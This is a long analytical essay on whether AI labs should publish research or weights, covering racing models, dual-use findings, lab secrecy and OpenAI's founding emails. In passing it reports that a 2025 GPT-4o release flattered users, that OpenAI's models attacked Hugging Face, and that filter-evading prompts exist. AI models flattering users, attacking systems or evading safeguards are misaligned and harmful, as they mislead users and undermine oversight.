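In an example with µ set at 2 and e at 1, team Ash has a capability of 1.2 and team Elm has 0.9. In the first case, neither team knows any capability, including its own, and both choose complete safety. If Ash cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster to the 50% chance of winning it already had, and that loss of half a point cancels the gain. The same is true for Elm, so neither team gains by cutting safety, and Ash wins on capability with no risk of disaster.

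If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is s = c/2, so Ash chooses 0.6 and Elm 0.45. The weaker team takes more risk because it would seldom win otherwise. Ash still wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster.

In the final case, both teams know everything, and Ash leads by 0.3. If Ash chose a safety level of 0.5, Elm could win by dropping to just under 0.2. Elm would do so because it values losing at zero and would have almost a 20% chance of success. Ash can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, its lead divided by e, which puts the chance of disaster at 70%.

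Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. If Ash had a capability of 1.8 and Elm 0.5, Ash would take every precaution because it would know it was safely ahead, but it would accept a 10% risk if it knew only its own capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
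|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Real laboratories can't return to that ignorance because they sell their models and outsiders test them. They can only choose how much to reveal, and the effect on safety depends on the circumstances. In the third row, where capability matters less and the teams are less hostile, the race is safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only about itself.

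These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the first AI settles everything, so coming second is worth nothing at maximum enmity. Every precaution reduces progress at a fixed rate, and the teams can't agree to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) changes some of these assumptions by letting two countries choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country that is sure of winning may decide to race, while one that is unsure may prefer a moratorium out of self-interest. In the earlier model, a team with a big lead was the most careful, because it could be careful without stopping.

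People playing such games do seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers had pairs of players race for at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each further round. Unsafe moves brought faster progress but added to a player's own risk. The players' behaviour fits that of the weaker team in the second case above, though a player in a short game has far less to lose than a company.

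Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn about each other's progress, not each other's methods, but their formula can still be used to compare publishing capability findings with publishing safety findings. If Ash publishes a method that halves its lead over Elm to 0.15, its safety level falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the risk of disaster rises to 85%. If someone instead publishes a safety technique that halves the progress lost to each precaution, Ash can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. A finding that does both leaves the risk at its original 70%.

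### Findings that serve both aims

That arithmetic supports publishing safety findings and withholding capability findings, provided someone can tell them apart. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested judging each item separately. She thought papers were less dangerous than code because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone. She also proposed publishing the code that defines an AI's goals, so that the public could check it, but not the code that makes the AI good at achieving them.

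Neither suggestion holds up very well today. Mistral and Moonshot needed only DeepSeek's papers to adopt its methods. A modern language model's behaviour comes from its training as a whole, so a developer can't publish a short piece of code from which people could learn what the model will try to do.

Learning from human feedback is the best-known finding that served both safety and development speed. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and picked the better one in each pair. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring the clips, and then trained the AI to earn high scores. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

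Five years later OpenAI used the method on GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those from the original, which had 175 billion parameters. The training improved safety by making the model more truthful and less abusive, but it also made the model much better at doing what customers asked. OpenAI built ChatGPT with the same method, and the product's success brought heavy investment into AI.

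A laboratory that published only safety research in 2017 would almost certainly have published this paper. In 2023, Christiano defended its publication. He thought that others would soon have developed the method anyway, and that safety researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study harder problems. Nobody can check the first claim, but it matters more, because withholding a finding can only delay it until someone else makes it.

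Interpretability has produced a smaller example. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model to write "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". The researchers wanted to understand models to make them safer. Later that year a group led by Daniel Fu and Tri Dao, who wanted an alternative to the Transformer that needed less computation, used copying tasks based on induction heads to find out what the existing alternatives did badly. They then designed a component, H3, that could do the tasks. A small model that combined H3 with only two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a Transformer of the same size. H3 did not replace the Transformer, but later designs from the same line of research are part of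 some commercial models.

Both papers would have counted as safety research if judged by the researchers' intentions. Judging papers by their effects would be better. By the arithmetic above, publication lowers the risk if it cuts the cost of precautions by a larger proportion than it cuts the leader's advantage. But hardly anyone could have estimated either proportion for human feedback in 2017, when researchers had used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The people classifying the papers also have a stake in the result. Researchers want to publish and can present almost any work as safety research, while their employers can claim that almost any of it is commercially sensitive.

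### The comparison with software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its developer first and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether AI researchers should be equally willing to publish work that someone could misuse. They compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A finding gives attackers little help if they would have discovered it anyway or lack the skill to use it. The same is true for defenders, who also need a remedy that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

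Software usually does well on those last two points. If researchers publish a flaw in a web browser, its developer can write one fix and send it to every copy. But if they publish a better way to imitate a person's voice, no single update can fix the problem. Banks can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but changing how millions of people respond to phone calls takes years. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses in people and institutions, which are harder to repair than code, so AI researchers should not simply adopt the customs of software security.

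The comparison looks different in 2026 because fixing software flaws has become the bottleneck. Publishing flaws was good practice only where somebody was ready to fix them. Publishing the details of every flaw in the open-source backlog at once would help attackers much more than defenders.

Some AI findings also resemble ordinary software flaws. If a researcher discovers a prompt that gets past a closed model's filters, the developer can often block it within days, so publishing it after a short wait does little harm. If the same prompt works on an open-weight model, publishing it may be unsafe because the developer can't block it in copies people have already downloaded.

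Shevlane and Dafoe considered only how publishing affects security, not its other benefits, such as scientific progress and useful products. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing for those benefits.

### What laboratories withhold, and why

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI, adopted one of the strictest publication policies. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its director, Nate Soares, feared that a deeper understanding of intelligence would help others build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. He also wanted his researchers to be free to follow an idea without worrying from the start about whether they could share it.

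MIRI had no product to protect, so safety was its main reason for keeping research private. The policy also prevented outsiders from correcting the work or building on it. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its main private research had largely failed. Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, and nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the withheld results would have been dangerous.

Google DeepMind's restrictions had a different purpose. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder for its staff to publish, citing seven current and former scientists. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, meant to stop competitors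 from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also cites former researchers who said the company held back work in which Google's own models did poorly and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Weaknesses in a widely used model are often safety findings, the kind that Bostrom most wanted developers to share. A company has reason to hide them to protect its products, but if it were worried only about safety, it would usually want users and other developers to know.

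The embargo might still improve safety as a by-product. Six months is about as long as the control work in Bostrom's example, and a company could use a lead of that length to take more care. The reported policy did not require Google to do so.

Bostrom predicted that secrecy would make hiring harder, and DeepMind's recent record partly supports this. According to figures from the data company Zeki, reported by Nolan, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have played a part, but staff also mentioned low morale, rivals' pay offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Anthropic, which does not publish most of its training methods, hired 22 people in 2025 for each one who left,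 so top researchers will evidently accept secrecy if the job is attractive enough.

Private AI companies as a group publish very little in scientific journals. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues examined all 317 that were worth over $1 billion at any time between 1998 and 2025. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports that over half had never led a paper or preprint. OpenAI received almost 40% of the group's citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The count understates how much these companies publish because it leaves out the blog posts and technical reports that many laboratories now use. One researcher quoted in the article pointed out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Google patented parts of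 the Transformer, but nobody pays to use it.

In 2026 the leading laboratories publish a good deal about what their models can do and how they tested them, but much less about how they trained them. Anthropic's December disclosures, for example, gave figures for computing and capability but few of the methods behind the gains. Outside evaluators, whom the companies invite to check for dangers, have also received little information about training methods.

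Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and helped produce its 2026 report on the risk of losing control of them. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) writes that every question METR put to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail, but it could ask whether their models reasoned in a form that people can't read. All four said they did not use such designs. The companies could also remove anything from the published answers, so for months only a few METR staff could discuss the full evidence with one another.

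The dispute sharpened that autumn, when Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both had recently promised evaluators independence. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) adds that the companies worried most about evaluators who worked inside them and might carry secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say so when the cuts are large.

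One can often tell whether a laboratory is keeping information secret for safety or for competitive reasons by looking at whom it keeps the information from. A laboratory that fears misuse has no reason to hide a model's faults from a trustworthy evaluator, or to stop that evaluator from telling the public that the faults exist, while one that fears competition has no special reason to hide instructions for making a pathogen, because its rivals don't want them. Training methods are harder to classify, because keeping them secret protects both profits and a lead that the company could use for safety work. For these, the removal test can be applied in reverse, by asking whether the company would still keep the method secret if no rival could profit from it. MIRI would have. DeepMind apparently would not, since the stated purpose of its reported embargo was to stop competitors from benefiting.

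### Whether faster open progress can be safer

Some people think that withholding capability research makes AI more dangerous. They argue that open progress lets people find faults in weak models, where mistakes do less harm, before anyone builds strong ones. It also keeps unused ideas from piling up and then causing a sudden jump in capabilities. Christiano made this second argument about training models with human feedback. He wrote that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then faced a more abrupt change.

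Such a jump could be large. By Ho and colleagues' fitted equation, a secret method equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing would bring the public more than eight months of normal frontier progress at once. If the developer had published the method early, other laboratories would have adopted it gradually, and safety researchers could have studied its effects on smaller models first.

The argument about faults is weaker as a case for publishing methods, because a developer can expose faults by letting people use a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI had not published its training method, and it could withdraw the model because it had not released the weights. Finding a fault early also helps only if developers repair it before they build the next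 model. Faster progress gives them less time to do so, which was Bostrom's objection.

Secrecy can still hide how close the danger is. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop* that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some of their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was growing dangerously fast. If they are right, the public learns about the most advanced models only when a company decides to release something or an employee talks to a journalist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes such secrecy as a likely result of racing, which also makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

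Cotra discusses the most complete remedy, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI. Under it, the United States and China would agree to make all AI research public while keeping model weights secure. Outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts matter, and a company's competitors, who understand the technology best, could report it for breaking a rule. Cotra likes the idea but admits it would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. The proposal therefore comes with a treaty to regulate the race. If one country published everything without such a treaty, its rivals would catch up and it would have less room to slow down.

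A smaller step would be to report what unreleased models can do and how they fail, without explaining how to train them. Governments could then prepare for a capability before it reached the public, and laboratories would keep most of their commercial secrets. Rivals would still learn what is possible. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of seeing that OpenAI's o1 worked.

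## Openness as a way to spread power

Some supporters of openness fear that whoever controls the most powerful AI will control everyone else, and they see release as the remedy. They would want AI released even if outsiders never found a fault in it or improved it. Their main reason is safety, if safety includes preventing concentrated power, and any gain in development speed is a by-product.

The argument that openness spreads power assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one laboratory decides, and that control by a few people is the gravest danger. It also assumes that if many people have systems of similar strength, they can restrain anyone who misuses one, and that publishing research or weights puts similar systems into many hands. OpenAI's founders relied on all four assumptions in 2015, and a lawsuit has since made public much of what they wrote to one another.

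### Building AI because others will

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of court exhibits and company releases. In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

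The plan still left some power with a small group. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. They would also keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back.

Even if somebody is bound to build AI, another competitor can make the outcome worse. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an online essay, argues that OpenAI made Google's DeepMind more dangerous than before by becoming a credible close rival. By sharing its results, OpenAI also made it easier for more rivals to appear, some of them less careful. Extra teams also make disaster more likely in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

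Altman could answer that if a race is coming anyway, it is better for a cautious team to be in it, but every later entrant can give the same reason. Musk gave up on OpenAI in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

### Scott Alexander's objection

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether their work might empower a Dr Evil. Sam Altman replied that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than everything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong.

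Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander answered in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought the founders were worrying about who would use a superhuman AI when nobody yet knew how to control one. In his parable, some people in the 1920s are so afraid of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they invent a version anyone can build from car parts, although a mistake in building it would destroy half the world. They post the instructions to every household, and the whole world is destroyed within a week.

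Alexander then described a race between Dr Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr Good can still win if the best researchers join him, but not if he publishes his discoveries along the way, because Dr Amoral can then download them and switch on the AI while Dr Good is still testing. Under full openness, the most careless person in the world decides how soon the AI is switched on. This is an extreme case of Bostrom's worry about a shrinking lead.

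The objection is strongest if AI improves very suddenly, which Alexander called a hard takeoff. He imagined an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and far beyond any human by 1 February. He based this partly on evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, and only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. If AI improves that way, giving everyone their own would do little good, because almost no time passes between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls. Researchers would also learn little about the later AI from testing the cow-level one.

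Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. Even then, he saw little to gain from it. Microsoft had once seemed likely to take over the internet, but competitors overtook it. A company that gained power slowly would also alarm the government, which could break it up. A company could defeat the government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond. In that case, Dr Evil would be a serious threat and nobody should send him research.

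That is a good argument against fearing companies, but it assumes the government is independent and well behaved. It doesn't help if the government itself is concentrating power, or if officials come to depend too heavily on a company to break it up. Alexander replied partly that extinction is much worse than bad rulers. People who think a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction will weigh the two risks differently.

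*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answers Alexander by arguing that a fast takeoff is unlikely, because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and an AI can gain knowledge only by interacting with the world. A secret project would therefore use a lot of resources and leave traces. Governments could find and stop it, with help from other AIs, if the public demanded transparency strongly enough. This last step is the weakest, because it relies on governments acting in time and rarely running secret projects of their own.

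So far, progress has been much more gradual than in Alexander's example. Rival laboratories have stayed within months of one another, and so have open and closed models. But the control problem he worried about remains, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed. Alexander focused on two scenarios, one where AI progress is sudden and AI is hard to control, and one where progress is slow and AI is easy to control. Progress has instead been slow while AI is hard to control, which gives people some time to learn from careless users' mistakes. This weakens his case against today's open-weight models, but it doesn't justify a promise to publish all future ones.

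### Whether many holders can restrain one

Altman's answer about Dr Evil works only if the good majority can stop an attack before it does damage. Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has a 10% chance of trying to seize control, and the attempt succeeds only if more than half of the holders try together. Suppose each also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness, that the others cannot stop.

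| Holders | Some of them seize control | Someone causes a catastrophe | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

Spreading the AI from one holder to three or five cuts the total risk by about half. Spreading it to fifty raises the risk to more than three times what it was with one, because the fifty can stop a would-be dictator but can't undo a catastrophe. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds wherever attack is easier than defence, as Amodei fears it is in biology.

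Defenders of openness can fairly reply that the 1% is not fixed. If society prepared well enough to cut it to 0.01%, the total risk with fifty holders would be only 0.5%, far less than the 11% with a single holder. But public release could create many more holders, and with 10,000 the risk would be 63% even after those preparations. Counting every download as a holder would overstate the danger, because most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to cause a disaster. Still, a developer who publishes weights can't choose who gets them.

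The calculation also treats the holders as independent. But if thousands of people run copies of the same open model, a hidden flaw in the original may affect all of them at once. That weakens the idea that their AIs would check one another.

On these numbers, fear of concentrated power is a better reason to have several developers, or to share a model with a few trusted groups, than to put the weights online. The best reply is that a small group is easy to capture. The frontier developers are all American, and their government has already blocked two of Anthropic's models. If that government is the danger, five companies under it may count as one holder. Weights that people in many countries have downloaded are much harder to seize.

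### Who can use what is released

Anyone can read a published method, but only someone with enough computers can use it at full scale. OpenAI's founders realised this within two years. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that university laboratories had once been able to compete with Google because its extra machines let it run more experiments at the same time, which he thought was a minor advantage. Engineers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so a group now needed 10 to 100 times as many machines to compete.

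A month later, in another of the emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December, Sutskever estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000 graphics chips; OpenAI had 600. Although OpenAI was founded to keep AI from belonging to a few, it was by then planning to become one of those few. Sutskever wanted 5,000 chips as soon as possible and eventually "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that Google could copy any published advance almost at once and apply it at a scale OpenAI could not afford. He argued that a small laboratory working in the open might therefore be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. If he was right, publishing research can concentrate power, because the richest developer gains the most from it.

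Released weights spread power more effectively than papers because the expensive training is already done, but running them still takes chips. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 needs four, so a university with 40 suitable chips could run ten copies at a time, while a company with 400,000 could run 100,000. If both use the model to do research or to attack and defend networks, the company has ten thousand times as many AI workers. When the founders spoke of many AIs keeping one another in check, they meant AIs of roughly equal strength, and releasing weights doesn't produce that balance.

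Open release can make people less dependent on a supplier without giving them equal power. It has also helped companies with far less computing power stay close behind the American leaders. So it has spread power to some extent, but mostly from a few large companies in one country to more companies in several countries, rather than to individuals.

Alexander's objection and the objection about computing power can't both apply in full. If computing power is scarce, publishing doesn't spread much power, but Dr Amoral probably can't do much with the plans he downloads, and governments can watch the few people who could. If computing power is plentiful, publishing spreads a great deal of power, including to Dr Amoral.

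### What the founders told one another

OpenAI's founders never planned to publish everything. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. According to CMSWire, the founding document committed OpenAI to open-sourcing technology for the public benefit only "when applicable".

OpenAI's founders also wanted to hire people. On 8 December 2015, Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to "attract top talent". He followed this with a draft of the opening paragraphs, in which he promised to spread AI as widely as possible so that its power would not be overly concentrated. Three days later, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An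 idealistic announcement was useful to a lab that expected richer rivals to outbid it. That doesn't make the ideals insincere, since they would hardly have attracted people who thought nobody at OpenAI believed in them.

In January 2016, an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever largely accepted the essay's reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had an enormous amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term,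 "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange in March of that year to defend itself against him.

TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes from this that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That seems about right as an explanation of why OpenAI published its early research. Recruitment is the only benefit of sharing that Sutskever mentioned, and none of the other founders on the email is on record as objecting. But a primary reason the founders started OpenAI was to keep Google from controlling AI alone, and without that fear they probably wouldn't have started it. Fear of concentrated power apparently wasn't a primary reason for publishing openly, though, and OpenAI would probably have published less if it hadn't needed to recruit.

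In March 2016, a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a more guarded reply than Sutskever's. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would always give away the benefits. He also repeated the argument that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad one, but admitted that he didn't have all the answers. Musk approved the draft. Like Sutskever, Brockman expected less openness later, but he didn't mention recruitment.

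### A dispute over control, a charter and GPT-2

In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that it needed a for-profit company to raise money for computers, and Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of that company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that September that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning one person's rule through artificial general intelligence, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk stopped funding OpenAI. In May 2026 Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk suggested he might pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

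Sutskever and Brockman also stood to gain by keeping Musk from taking over, but they lost their largest donor by refusing him, so their fear was evidently real. Still, the founders wanted to spread power only up to a point. Sutskever and Brockman wanted to divide control of the company, and nobody in the dispute suggested publishing more. Musk had already worried that July that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed.

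In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles. It committed OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and it described publishing most of its research as something OpenAI did "today". OpenAI expected to publish less of its usual research because of safety and security concerns, but planned to share more research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter made Sutskever's private forecast official policy but omitted his reference to recruitment.

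OpenAI first acted on this with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. At first, OpenAI released only a version with about 124 million parameters, instead of the full 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the larger model to produce fake news and spam. Before the full release, it shared the model with research partners, and one group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

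The staged release lasted nine months but delayed public access to such a model for less time than that. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 in computing. Preventing misuse was probably OpenAI's main reason for waiting, since it had no product to protect in 2019 and eventually published the weights, though some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. This was also the first public case in which OpenAI put concern about misuse ahead of spreading power, at least temporarily.

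### Open release as a weapon against a rival

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 but had not released its weights. That August the start-up Stability AI helped release Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that quickly became popular. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. In the email, an exhibit reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he wanted to do this "before Stability or someone else does". He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

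Altman added that OpenAI could probably make a better-aligned model than others would, and that a model of GPT-3's ability no longer posed much risk. The claim about alignment is a safety reason, but he put the competitive reasons first. The plan also reversed the argument that openness spreads power, because OpenAI would have given away a weaker model so that fewer organisations could afford to build strong ones.

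The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, as Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* reprints 2022 texts from that evidence between Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and went on to complain that it was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Without the second remark, the first could pass for concern about the company's mission.

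Murati wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible. She thought setting the standard for a large new group of developers would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing a model out within weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar one, and said this did not fit her motivations. OpenAI's leaders disagreed about timing and purpose, but in these messages none of them argued that a release would keep OpenAI itself from becoming too powerful. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model for almost three years.

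### GPT-4 and gpt-oss

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long technical report that left out the model's size, its training data and the methods and computing used to train it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever, who had anticipated secrecy on safety grounds in his 2016 email, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to overtake it. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. When Musk sued in 2024, he too alleged that the secrecy was mainly commercial, The Decoder reported.

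OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention a free model could win. In January 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone in the company agreed and that open source was not the top priority. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August. Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

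This revived the political argument in a national form, with American models as a counterweight to Chinese ones. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a considerably stronger model that it kept closed. Developers who downloaded gpt-oss became less dependent on any one supplier, but OpenAI kept the advantage that its founders had once thought nobody should have. Competition from China appears to have determined the timing of the gpt-oss release, since Altman's concern about concentrated power was already ten years old.

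### What the court decided

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit mission that he had funded. The trial did not settle what the founders had promised, although many people had expected it to. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

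Jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so neither side can cite the result as proof of what OpenAI's founders intended. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI maintains that its mission never implied open-sourcing artificial general intelligence, and Musk's "Yup" makes it hard for him to claim he believed otherwise. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced models, Musk replied, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

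A ruling on the merits would have decided only whether the founders' messages created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman broke it. They could have owed Musk a non-profit without having to release GPT-4's weights. They could also have published their early research mainly to recruit people without breaking any promise to him.

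## What developers' stated reasons and conduct show

A lawsuit made the private messages of OpenAI's founders public, but outsiders have to judge most other developers by what they announce and do. In July 2026 much of the American technology industry signed a joint statement on why model weights should stay open. The companies' conduct before and after it is a good check on the reasons they gave.

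### The letter of July 2026

On 16 July Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see).

Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist in 2025, and that the White House considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked those plans, but some of those officials had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open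 source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the options in July 2026 included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

In Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), 25 companies and organisations urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They begin with the success of open-source software, then give three economic arguments. Open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, create competition at every level of the industry, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The signatories turn to danger in the sixth of ten paragraphs, where they concede that nobody can recall released weights but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In the seventh, they describe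 openness as possibly "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They use the rest of the letter to ask for public investment and defend distillation.

PPC Land, an advertising trade site, counted 77 signatories on 27 July, and Microsoft (2026), which posted the same letter, counted more than 270 by 3 August. Google, OpenAI and Amazon joined over the first weekend. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

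Most of the signatories would profit from cheap, capable models that anyone can run. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Replit and Notion build products on other companies' models. Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

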